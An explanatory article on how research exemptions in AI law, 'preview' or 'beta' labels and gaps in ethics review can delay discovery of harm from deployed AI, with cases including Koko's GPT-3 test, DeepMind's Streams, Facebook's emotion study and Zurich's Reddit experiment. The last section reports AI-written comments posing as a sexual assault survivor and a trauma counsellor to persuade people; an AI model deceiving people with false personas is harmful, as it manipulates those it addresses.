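# Research exemptions, trial labels and the scrutiny of harm from deployed AI

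## What are research exemptions and trial labels, and what could they delay?

A research exemption is a clause in a law that removes or relaxes duties because an activity counts as research, development or testing. A trial label is a word such as "preview", "beta", "experimental" or "pilot" that presents a system as unfinished while people are already using it. Both are common in artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, exempts systems built purely for scientific research, and AI companies often release new products to the public as previews or betas. Such exemptions and labels could delay both the discovery of harm and the response to it. There is also a good case for the exemptions, and some reason to think that the word "research" can bring scrutiny sooner.

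### Exemption, label and reputation

A research exemption changes what the law requires. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), a guide for software developers, describes the two main exemptions in the EU's AI Act. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, also exempts scientific research from some of its duties.

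A trial label usually changes nothing in law. Most of the AI Act's duties for developers begin when they place a system on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, stress that the supply can be free of charge, and that offering a download or access over the cloud may be enough. So a company that lets anyone in Europe try a free "research preview" has probably placed it on the market, whatever the word on the button. (The meaning of "commercial activity" is less clear, as they admit.)

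The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, is an exception. Article 4(3) stops member states from blocking unfinished software that does not meet those requirements, provided the developer supplies it only for the limited period that testing requires and visibly marks it as non-compliant and for testing only. Software that has been labelled "beta" for three years would not obviously qualify.

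People may discount a warning because it concerns a respected person or body. That tendency, if it exists, is a reputational shield. It can operate without any exemption or label, and a start-up with no reputation can still use an exemption. When the US Coast Guard investigated the Titan submersible, which imploded in 2023 with five people aboard, it listed "allowances for scientific operations" and the operator's "favorable reputation" as separate means of evading scrutiny, according to CBS News' *Titan submersible owner OceanGate used "intimidation tactics" to avoid scrutiny before implosion*.

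### The word "research" works in two directions

Under rules that protect research subjects, classifying work as research triggers oversight. *A risk screening tool for ethical appraisal of evidence-generating initiatives* describes the line between research and practice as what has traditionally decided whether work gets formal ethical scrutiny. The Common Rule, which mainly covers research that the US government funds or conducts, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", a phrase that UNC's glossary entry *Human Subjects Research (HSR)* takes from the regulation. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people before it starts, may have to approve such work. Ordinary practice does not need this approval.

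The paediatrician Richard Smithells complained that he needed permission to give a drug to half of his patients but needed none to give it to all of them. *Research ethics committees* repeats the remark in a critique of the rules for Finnish ethics committees. Giving the drug to half of the patients is a trial because it creates a comparison, while giving it to everyone is ordinary care, even though nobody may then learn whether it works.

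By contrast, product rules require oversight by default for the products they cover, and suspend it for work labelled "research". An organisation therefore has reason to choose whichever label brings less oversight.

Some people try to avoid ethics review by denying that their work is research. A contributor to the blog of PRIM&R, a US association for people who work in research ethics, reports that some individuals "bent on avoiding interaction with IRBs" cite the generalizable-knowledge test to show that they need no review. *What is a reasonable framework for new non-validated treatments?* raises the same concern about clinicians who disguise research as ordinary care. Practitioners clearly know of this tactic, but neither source measures how often it is used.

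Firms facing the AI Act's compliance costs and fines have a motive to restructure commercial work as research and stay technically within the rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies "avoision", which is conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The paper cites estimates that compliance with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue.

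The precedents that Yew and colleagues cite are mixed. Japan routinely used a scientific exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year in the name of research, but in US patent law, defendants who claimed an "experimental use" exemption for commercial work lost. Yew and colleagues also concede that there is little documentation so far of firms exploiting the AI Act in this way, so their account is a forecast based on firms' incentives.

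Because the two tests are in different laws, a company could in principle use both names for one activity. If it shows two versions of a chatbot to two groups of users and compares the results, it might call this product improvement when asked about ethics review, and testing when asked about product duties. Under Recital 25 of the AI Act, all research and development should follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but a recital explains the purpose of a law and creates no duty on its own.

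### Why laws exempt research at all

The official reasons for the exemption, given in Recital 25, are to support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research and development. There is also a practical reason, which is that a developer cannot document the accuracy of a system that nobody has run. Early tests reveal faults while few people are exposed to them, and requiring full product documentation before the first experiment would give developers a reason to test less or later.

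The burden would fall hardest on small studies. For a "high-risk" system, such as one for use in hiring or policing, Wernick and Meding list risk management for the system's whole life, records of design choices and data, measures against bias, and backup and fail-safe plans. A university group that published such a system would have to meet the same requirements as Meta or Google, and keep meeting them long after the paper came out. They argue that most researchers lack the time, money and expertise to do this.

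They think the exemptions are too narrow for current scientific practice. Major conferences encourage researchers to upload their models and code alongside a paper, but doing so may count as placing a system on the market, which would void the exemption. They accept that reading the exemptions generously should not weaken companies' obligations.

Another argument comes from medicine, where research can face much heavier requirements than practice. *Research ethics committees* warns that these extra requirements may tempt doctors to go on introducing new treatments unsystematically. That makes harm as well as benefit harder to discover, since a treatment planned as research from the start is more likely to yield evidence that supports a conclusion.

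These arguments are strongest for laboratory work, where only the developer's staff are near the system. They are weaker when the public can get hurt, which is a reason for the AI Act to keep real-world testing outside the general exclusion.

### Five dates and three lags

To tell whether anything was delayed, we need five dates: when the organisation deployed the system, when the system first caused harm, when the organisation learned of the harm, when outsiders learned of it, and when an authority or the organisation acted. Here is an invented case.

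| Date | Event | Lag that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2025 | A company opens a "preview" of a chatbot that answers questions about medicines | |
| 3 March 2025 | A user follows a wrong answer about a dose and ends up in hospital | |
| 1 July 2025 | An engineer reading complaints traces several of them to one fault | Detection lag: 120 days |
| 29 September 2025 | A newspaper reports the fault | Disclosure lag: 90 days |
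| 28 November 2025 | A regulator orders the company to withdraw the chatbot | Response lag: 60 days |

The detection lag runs from the first harm until the responsible organisation knows of it. The disclosure lag runs from then until outsiders know. The response lag runs from when outsiders know until an authority or the organisation acts. In this case the three lags add up to 270 days. This total excludes the four weeks between deployment and the first harm, because there was nothing yet to discover.

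In practice, detection and disclosure can happen almost together, as when a journalist finds the harm and telephones the company, and the disclosure lag is then close to zero. A company may also repair a fault without disclosing it, which ends the harm while the disclosure lag continues. The date when the organisation learned of the harm is often the hardest to establish, because a complaint in an unread inbox is not quite knowledge, and the documents that would settle the matter usually belong to the organisation.

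In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. Where they knew both dates, the database's listed date for the incident came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and the middle half of cases ranged from 5 to 485 days. This gap corresponds roughly to the detection and disclosure lags combined. The two are hard to separate because companies rarely report incidents themselves. Of the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could match to companies' US securities filings, the companies had reported fewer than 2%. Many database entries give no date of harm, so *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates the distribution of reporting delays and corrects its counts for them, much as epidemiologists do with late reports of disease.

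### How each could lengthen a lag

A research exemption could lengthen the detection lag by removing a duty to monitor systems in use. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, but this requirement doesn't apply to systems outside the Act. In the invented case, nobody would have had to read the complaints by any particular date.

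The exemption could also lengthen the disclosure lag by removing a duty to report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that the Act requires serious incidents to be reported within 2 to 15 days, though to authorities and not to the public. This requirement doesn't apply to exempt systems. Yew and colleagues describe how the delay could outlast the research if data or models from exempt work "leak" into commercial products, along with faults that nobody was required to look for.

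All this assumes that a duty would otherwise exist, which is often not the case. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws that specifically require reports of AI incidents, and New York's law takes effect in 2027. The two state laws cover only a few leading developers and very grave events. Most AI systems in use fall under no such law, so a research exemption would not remove any reporting duty for them.

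Trial labels could delay scrutiny only by changing what people expect. A user who has read that a product is experimental may not complain about a wrong answer, so engineers receive fewer complaints and the detection lag grows. Journalists and officials may likewise dismiss a failure as normal for a new product, which would lengthen the response lag. *Applying Standards to Advance Upstream & Downstream Ethics in Large Language Models* (2023) makes a related argument that a blanket warning that a chatbot may be wrong shifts responsibility onto the user, and that no newspaper could get away with printing such a notice on its front page. That argument is about fairness and includes no measurement of how users behave. A label could also have the opposite effect, since it may make users more alert to errors or invite them to report faults.

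A reputational shield would mainly lengthen the response lag, because outsiders who have already received the warning give the organisation the benefit of the doubt. It could also lengthen the detection lag if managers trust the organisation's reputation and dismiss what staff tell them.

### Only harms that surfaced can be studied

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public incident database. Someone must be able to detect the harm and recognise it as a failure of AI. A record of it must survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. Losses compound across the filters, so if half the cases reaching each filter passed it (an invented figure), one harm in 64 would end up in the database.

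Some harms are also more likely to go unrecorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a shocking reply from an American chatbot, which goes viral and is easily recorded, with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. In their example, no victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern. *Scheming in the wild* adds that databases built on news stories favour novel and emotive cases over technical ones.

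Research on company fraud shows how large the hidden part can be. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which brought sudden extra scrutiny to its former clients. Suppose that fraud was equally common among those clients and other firms. If investigators then found it three times as often among the former clients, they must normally catch at most one fraud in three, since even the extra scrutiny will have missed some. Dyck and colleagues found a rate of about one in three, with estimates from 29% to 52% depending on the kind of misconduct. A similar estimate for AI would need an event that put one group of developers under sudden scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

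The recorded detection lags are therefore probably too short on average. An unnoticed harm that began two years ago already has a lag of at least two years, but it is in no database. Exempt systems may be especially scarce in the record, because no one has to monitor them or report on them. Failures at well-known companies, however, may surface sooner than those at obscure ones because the press watches them closely, even if their reputation gives them some protection.

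A long lag on a "preview" also doesn't show that the label caused the lag. The median of 117 days covers all kinds of AI incidents, including many with finished products. Companies also tend to put trial labels on new systems with few users, which would have more faults and fewer people to notice them whatever they were called. Better evidence would come from comparing similar harms with and without the label, or from an internal document in which someone gives the system's research status as the reason for not looking for harm or not reporting it.

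## When do AI experiments on people escape ethics review?

Under the Common Rule, an institutional review board (IRB) gives a project full review only if the project is research, involves human subjects, is run by someone the rule binds, and fits none of the rule's exemptions. Of these conditions, only the exemptions take much account of risk, so a project can escape review before anyone has asked how much harm it could do.

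### Four tests before full review

Under the "generalizable knowledge" test, whether something is research depends on its purpose, and the definition includes testing and evaluation. Even a company that assigns its users at random, as a clinical trial does, can say that its purpose was only to find out which version of a chatbot to ship. Under guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a plan to publish does not by itself turn a quality-improvement project into research. Some activities never count as research under the Common Rule. UNC Research's *Final (Revised) Common Rule* lists public health surveillance, data collection for criminal investigations, and intelligence and defence operations among them.

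Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), a living person is a human subject if an investigator either obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information that identifies the person. A researcher who chats with pseudonymous volunteers therefore has human subjects even if she never learns their names. A researcher who only downloads public posts usually has none, because she has no contact with the writers and the posts are not private.

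The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018) applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Many universities choose to apply it to all their research, but a company using its own money doesn't have to follow it. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules that require IRB review for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds them. Those rules may cover a private firm that tests diagnostic software on patients, but they usually don't cover one that tests a general chatbot.

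The exemptions cover projects that are research, do involve people, and still don't need the usual review. (They differ from the research exemptions in AI laws, which release a project because it *is* research.) Three of them matter most for AI:

- Educational practice covers normal teaching methods in ordinary educational settings, if the study is unlikely to harm students' learning or the assessment of their teachers. A comparison of an AI tutor with the usual exercises might qualify.
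- Benign behavioural interventions must be brief, harmless and painless, and unlikely to offend or embarrass anyone. The subjects must be adults who agree in advance. If the researchers mislead them about the purpose, the subjects must have agreed beforehand to that too.
- Secondary use covers information that somebody collected for another purpose, if it is publicly available or if the researchers record it so that nobody can readily identify the people concerned.

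Exempt studies usually get some scrutiny, because at most universities the IRB's office decides whether an exemption applies. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) also requires a "limited IRB review" for some exempt studies, such as surveys that record sensitive answers alongside names. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a hospital project that ran AI on old scans, which the IRB looked at and exempted because the team had removed the patients' identities. A project excluded by one of the earlier tests may never reach an IRB, because the people running it can decide for themselves that it is not research.

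In a full review, the board checks that the risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits and that subjects will give informed consent, unless it waives consent. The rule also requires institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that put people at risk. A project that escapes review also escapes this reporting duty, so its detection lag and disclosure lag could both be longer.

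Here is how three typical projects fare.

| Test | Company compares two versions of a chatbot | Hospital adopts an AI tool to improve its own care | University studies public posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it research? | Arguable | No: drops out here | Yes |
| Does it involve human subjects? | Yes, the company interacts with users | | Usually not: drops out here |
| Does the rule bind the body? | Not without federal money: drops out here | | |
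| Does an exemption apply? | | | Secondary use, if the posts did count as identifiable private information |

In spring 2025 the US government cut back the bodies that interpret and enforce the rule. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel of volunteer experts, had advised HHS since 2003. Its recent work included the use of AI in research on people (Bourque and Hesse, 2025, *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research*). The committee was terminated on 31 March 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee* page. The HHS office that oversees IRBs shrank to about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength, according to the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. These cuts leave more of the decisions about unfamiliar AI projects to the institutions that want to run them.

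### Koko: an exemption that nobody had to grant

Koko is a non-profit service on which people in distress exchange short supportive messages with anonymous volunteers, through apps such as Discord and Telegram. In October 2022 it let the volunteers use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft replies, which they could edit or reject before sending. GPT-3 wrote at least part of about 30,000 messages. About 4,000 people received them, according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023). Koko ended the test after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile", its co-founder Rob Morris told Gizmodo in *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*.

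The test became known only because Morris announced it on Twitter on 6 January 2023. He wrote that recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages more highly than those written by humans alone, and that response times had halved. But he said the approach failed once "people learned the messages were co-created by a machine". Readers took this to mean that Koko had not told its users about the AI. Morris replied that by "people" he meant himself and his team.

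What users knew is partly in dispute. Morris told Vice, in *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), that each message carried the words "written in collaboration with kokobot", and that Koko introduced the bot to users when they joined. But Edwards noted in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Koko promised on its Discord page to connect users with "real people who truly get you". Recipients could opt out only by not reading the message. Users probably had some notice, but a distressed person would not learn from the word "kokobot" that a new language model had drafted the reply, or that Koko was comparing how people rated the results.

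Morris defended the lack of ethics review by saying that the test would have fallen into an "exempt" category if it had been a university study. He pointed out that Koko collected no identifying information and did not plan to publish, but neither point makes the test exempt. The lack of a plan to publish affects, at most, whether the test was research, and whether Koko collected identifying information doesn't matter once an investigator interacts with people. The exemption for benign interventions covers only adults who agree beforehand, while most people who have used Koko are adolescents, according to figures from its website cited in New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023).

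Koko did not need an exemption. Morris said that it had no federal funding, according to Kowatek's *ChatGPT used by mental health tech app in AI experiment with users*, so the Common Rule did not bind it. In covering the story, Edwards and Gizmodo both first wrote that experiments without informed consent were illegal, and both had to publish corrections.

A few months before the GPT-3 test, Koko had run another experiment, with Stony Brook University. In August and September 2022 it directed young adults whose posts suggested that they might harm themselves to a chatbot. The chatbot randomly gave them either a crisis hotline number or a short automated exercise, and 374 people took part. Stony Brook's IRB decided that the university's share of the work was not human subjects research, because Koko had recruited the participants and the university team had only analysed data without names.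 The rule did not cover Koko either, because it was a private body, so a randomised experiment on people at risk of suicide had no full review.

Nobody has documented an injury from the GPT-3 messages, though no outsider could look for one while the test was running. Morris announced the test about three months after it took place, and without the announcement outsiders might have learned of it much later. Within days of the announcement, Morris said that Koko's clinical advisory board was meeting to discuss IRB approval for future work.

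### Streams: patient records under the heading of care

Morris argued that his test would have been exempt research. In London, the Royal Free hospital trust and DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, maintained that one of their projects was not research at all. The Common Rule does not apply in Britain, but British rules on medical records also treat research differently from care. A hospital can rely on a patient's implied consent to share records for that patient's own "direct care", but research on identifiable records needs explicit consent or official approval.

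The project was Streams, a phone app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. It applied a fixed formula from the National Health Service (NHS) to blood tests and used no machine learning. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, trace what happened. Identifiable records began flowing to servers working for DeepMind on 18 November 2015, and they included every admission, discharge and transfer at the trust's hospitals since 2010. DeepMind announced the project on 24 February 2016 without mentioning how much data it held. *New Scientist* revealed the extent on 29 April 2016. (Hodson was the reporter who broke that story, so the paper is not a neutral account, though it rests largely on published documents.)

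The trust explained its position in a letter to the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient information in England. Royal Free Hospital's *Request for information* (2016) describes Streams as direct care and "very different" from systems that use patient data for research. It adds that testing on live data is normal practice, and a safety requirement, before a hospital relies on any new IT system. The tests had taken up 13 days between December 2015 and May 2016. The letter also mentions a separate application to a research ethics committee for a project to develop new algorithms, so the partners knew about the research review process.

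The obvious weakness in their argument was that clinicians were not yet using Streams to treat anyone, as the trust had said in its letter. In *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), the National Data Guardian concluded from this that implied consent for direct care could not justify the transfer. Powles and Hodson add that, by the trust's own figures, kidney injury affects about one in six inpatients. Many people in the dataset had never had the relevant blood test, and some had died. The contract also covered much more than the app, allowing DeepMind to build tools for "a range of diagnoses and organ systems".

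On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) says the trust had not adequately told patients about the test. The regulator imposed no fine but asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, DeepMind's Suleyman and King (2017) conceded that the company had underestimated the rules on patient data, had thought of its work as technology for clinicians and had not been accountable enough to patients.

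If the harm is the loss of confidentiality itself, the disclosure lag was 163 days, from the first transfer to the *New Scientist* story. The response lag, from the story to the ICO's ruling, was 430 days, more than twice as long. Part of the response came before the ruling. The partners stopped using Streams for several months from July 2016 while they registered it as a medical device.

Calling the work care rather than research probably made disclosure take longer. Research on these records without patients' consent would have required an application to an official advisory group before the data was transferred, and the group could have questioned the amount. DeepMind and other London institutions called their later projects research, got approval before starting, and were open about how much data they would use. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind had by then been through a public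 row over Streams.

There is also a hint that DeepMind's reputation protected it from scrutiny. A memorandum of January 2016 listed "reputational gain from a strategic alliance with an unrivalled partner" among the reasons for the trust to work with DeepMind. This shows that the trust thought highly of DeepMind, but not that anybody dismissed a warning for that reason.

The law was still disputed after the ruling. *The Ethical Digital Surgeon* reports that the audit, by the law firm Linklaters, found that the hospital and DeepMind had not acted unlawfully. The National Data Guardian (2018) replied that, by custom and practice in the health service, implied consent covers sharing data for direct care or local clinical audit.

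### Hospital AI as quality improvement

A US hospital can use a similar argument without moving data to an outside company. If it introduces an AI tool to improve its own service, it can label the project as quality improvement, which is not research under the Common Rule.

Genetic Literacy Project's *Artificial consent* (2020) excerpts an investigation by the health news outlet STAT into tools that predict which patients will deteriorate, return to hospital or die soon. Hospitals often did not tell patients or their families about these tools. Some also withheld data on how well the tools worked, on the grounds that they were not conducting research. This is unusually direct evidence on whether a project's non-research status delays the discovery of harm, because the hospitals themselves gave that status as their reason for not disclosing. Outsiders would need the withheld data to find out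 whether a model was missing deteriorating patients.

*Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a more recent example, a pilot of software that writes up notes of medical appointments. The pilot's own governance team, which included lawyers and senior doctors, judged that the work was quality improvement and did not seek IRB review. The results then appeared in a journal, where other hospitals can learn from them. The hospital's reasoning may well be correct under the rule, which depends on purpose, but the case shows how small the difference between quality improvement and research can be. A separate oversight committee did advise on consent and privacy.

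Nobody seems to have measured how often hospitals introduce AI this way without telling patients. The available figures are indirect:

- In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, according to Healthcare Dive.
- When Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults in June 2026 whether healthcare providers had ever used AI in their care, 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure.
- Hospitals' own checks are patchy. Among those using predictive models in 2023, 61% had tested them on their own patients for accuracy and 44% for bias, as the Association of Health Care Journalists reports in *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

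The gap between the first two figures suggests that many patients don't know about the tools, but it does not show that hospitals concealed anything. A patient may have forgotten a notice or never been treated in a department that uses the tools.

Some health systems tell patients when they use AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* describes one that chose to disclose when a clinician's message began as an AI draft, and kept doing so as standard practice. A California law in force since 2025 requires a disclaimer on some AI-generated messages to patients. Under either the health system's practice or the law, a patient might still not learn that a risk score had influenced a doctor's decision.

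### Could boards review everything?

The usual defence of these gaps is that most changes to products and services are low-risk and reviewing all of them would be unworkable. This is clearly right about volume. A large web firm could realistically test 10,000 changes a year, which would require 40 review decisions every working day, many of them about details such as the wording of a button. A board that spent its time on those would have less time for dangerous studies.

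The exemption for benign interventions rests on similar reasoning. SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) explains that review is likely to add little protection when the risk of harm is low and people have agreed in advance. Hospitals can also point to their long use of decision aids, such as automatic readers of heart traces, without discussing each one with patients. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) uses that example to ask what AI should change.

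Low risk and prior agreement are reasonable conditions for skipping review, but the cases meet them to different degrees. The note-writing pilot comes closest, because the clinicians volunteered and treatment otherwise went on as before. Streams posed little physical danger while clinicians were not relying on it, but its 1.6 million patients had not consented. Koko's users were in distress, and many were probably teenagers. *Modernizing the Institutional Review Board Process for Implementation Science* describes quality improvement as usually refining existing processes, with minimal risk beyond routine care. An unproven model that predicts which patients will deteriorate does not fit that description well, because it can change their treatment.

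The bigger problem for the defence is that these projects avoided review because of their funding or stated purpose, not their level of risk. Koko was outside the rule because it was privately funded, and Streams avoided research approval because its owners called it care. The hospitals' prediction tools were outside the rule because their stated purpose was local improvement. A much riskier project with the same funding or stated purpose could have avoided review for the same reason.

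Brief screening is also an alternative to full review of every experiment. Some institutions already have a faster review route for quality improvement. A few questions about whether the people affected are vulnerable and whether they know what is happening would take a minute to answer for a test of a button's wording, and would probably have led to a closer review of Koko's experiment.

A 2002 Maryland law requires anyone who does research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, whoever pays for it. Critics invoked it in 2014 against Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions. In Maryland, Koko would have had to argue that its test was not research or that an exemption applied, because private funding alone would not have put it outside the regulations. But even under this law, a hospital could still call a new prediction tool quality improvement, and a company could still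 say that it was only testing its product.

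## Does calling something research bring scrutiny sooner?

Outsiders can't examine a test that a company runs on its users without telling anyone. A researcher who runs the same test usually wants to publish it, and her paper will give the dates, the number of people and what she did to them. Journals also ask about ethics. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, requires authors to name the committee that approved an experiment on people and to confirm that the subjects gave informed consent, according to the policy quoted in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014). Critics can then check the work against those rules. A hospital or start-up that avoids the word "research" may therefore avoid public scrutiny as well as ethics review.

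### Do people object more to an experiment than to an untested change?

Some evidence suggests that people judge experiments more harshly than untested changes. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first study, 413 online participants read about a hospital director who wants to reduce deadly infections from catheters. In one version, the director puts safety reminders on every doctor's badge, and in another, on posters in the treatment rooms. In a third version, the director runs an experiment that randomly assigns patients to one or the other.

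Each participant rated one version from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. The experiment scored far lower than the badges (by 0.94 standard deviations) and the posters (by 1.32). The effect was smaller outside medicine. It averaged 0.44 standard deviations across six subjects, including self-driving cars and pension enrolment, and was close to zero for a seventh, basic income. Healthcare workers objected about as strongly as the public.

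In four of the experiments, the researchers also analysed people's written reasons. Of those who rated an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who rated a plain policy made this complaint, although the policy was also imposed without any mention of consent.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, object that ratings can look like this even if nobody minds experiments. Suppose that 30% of diners can't digest dairy and a different 30% are allergic to peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30% of diners, but a random draw between the two is unacceptable to 60%. The experiment should therefore be compared with the option that each person likes less. Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate the ratings for the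 less-liked option. When they did, the aversion disappeared in the seven scenarios they re-analysed. They think the other two scenarios, both medical, have design flaws. For example, the hospital director in the experiment knows two ways to prevent deaths but gives each patient only one of them, for no stated reason.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, responded by asking 1,955 people to rate an experiment and the two policies it compared. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. But while 44% ranked the experiment worst, 37% ranked it best.

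Researchers still disagree about experiment aversion. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reports seven replications with 5,200 people, and only the exact replication found the effect, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the other six changed so many details at once that nobody can tell which changes mattered. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below both options it compared, while 6% to 35% rated it above both.

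People who disapprove of an experiment in a survey may still choose it. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans how to run a scheme that helps poor households replace old fridges. Only 39% picked an experiment as the morally best option, but 72% of a separate group chose it when their vote could decide what happened to 200 real households. (The second group could also earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want good data.)

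A sizeable minority probably dislikes experiments as such, but its size depends heavily on how researchers describe the case. None of these studies changed only the word "research" or "experiment". The experimental versions usually also added random assignment and an admission that nobody knew which option was better. The researchers also told participants about every experiment, so the results can suggest how people respond once they know, but not how soon they find out.

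### Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether emotions spread between friends online. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some containing negative words from another. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand words, a tiny effect (0.02 standard deviations), although the average could hide a larger effect on users who were already depressed. Critics objected mainly that Facebook had not asked users for permission.

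The published paper, which now opens with Verma's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), supplies most of the dates.

| Date | Event | Days since the experiment began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2012 | Facebook starts the experiment | 0 |
| 23 October 2013 | *PNAS* receives the paper | 651 |
| 2 June 2014 | *PNAS* publishes it online | 873 |
| 28 June 2014 | Public criticism is under way | 899 |
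| 30 June 2014 | Cornell University explains its role | 901 |
| 22 July 2014 | *PNAS* prints an expression of concern | 923 |

The disclosure lag was 873 days, counted from the first day of the experiment because Facebook knew what it was doing from the start. About three-quarters of that time passed before the authors submitted the paper. The response lag, from publication to the expression of concern, was 50 days. The paper had been online for 26 days before the controversy began, and reactions then came within days. The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study Source* (2014) lists a criticism that the law professor James Grimmelmann posted on 28 June. The privacy group EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that Facebook had deceived users and broken an earlier privacy order.

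Two of the paper's three authors had worked at Cornell, but Cornell's IRB had not reviewed the experiment. Facebook had already run it by the time anyone consulted the board, according to *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*. Cornell argued that Facebook had done the research independently and that Cornell professor Jeffrey Hancock had seen only the results, not the users' data. The board therefore concluded that he was not directly engaged in research on people. Michelle Meyer, who led the 2019 studies of attitudes to experiments, agreed that federal policy did not require a review, as VentureBeat's *Cornell University* reports.

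This reasoning may be right under the Common Rule, which did not bind Facebook, but it fits poorly with some of the record. The paper credits all three authors with designing the research, and Cornell said that Hancock had taken part in "initial discussions". Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for *PNAS*, believed that the university's board had approved the study, though the board's review had never examined the experiment itself. She had chaired such a board for ten years and decided that the journal should not second-guess this one, according to emails collected by The Laboratorium.

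Facebook also ran many tests that it did not publish. Goel (2014), in *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry*, notes that it routinely varied the number of ads or the size of photos, often without users' knowledge. The published test drew far more attention than these, but it also involved people's moods, which matter more to them than the size of a photo. *Untangling research and practice* argues that growing discomfort with "big data" fuelled the anger, and that researchers who focused on consent forms and review boards missed the point. If so, publishing the test brought Facebook's practices to public attention, and the fact that it was research was only part of what upset people.

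### Zurich's AI-written comments on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-generated replies there from dozens of accounts to see whether the AI could change people's minds. The researchers checked the replies before posting them, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots made more than a thousand comments, and that some posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

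The researchers revealed the experiment themselves. They emailed the forum's moderators, admitted breaking its rule against AI-generated comments and apologised, but maintained that the topic's importance justified it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The moderators told the public on 26 April 2025, five to six months after the experiment had started. The disclosure came much sooner than in Facebook's case, and the researchers did not wait for a journal to publish their paper.

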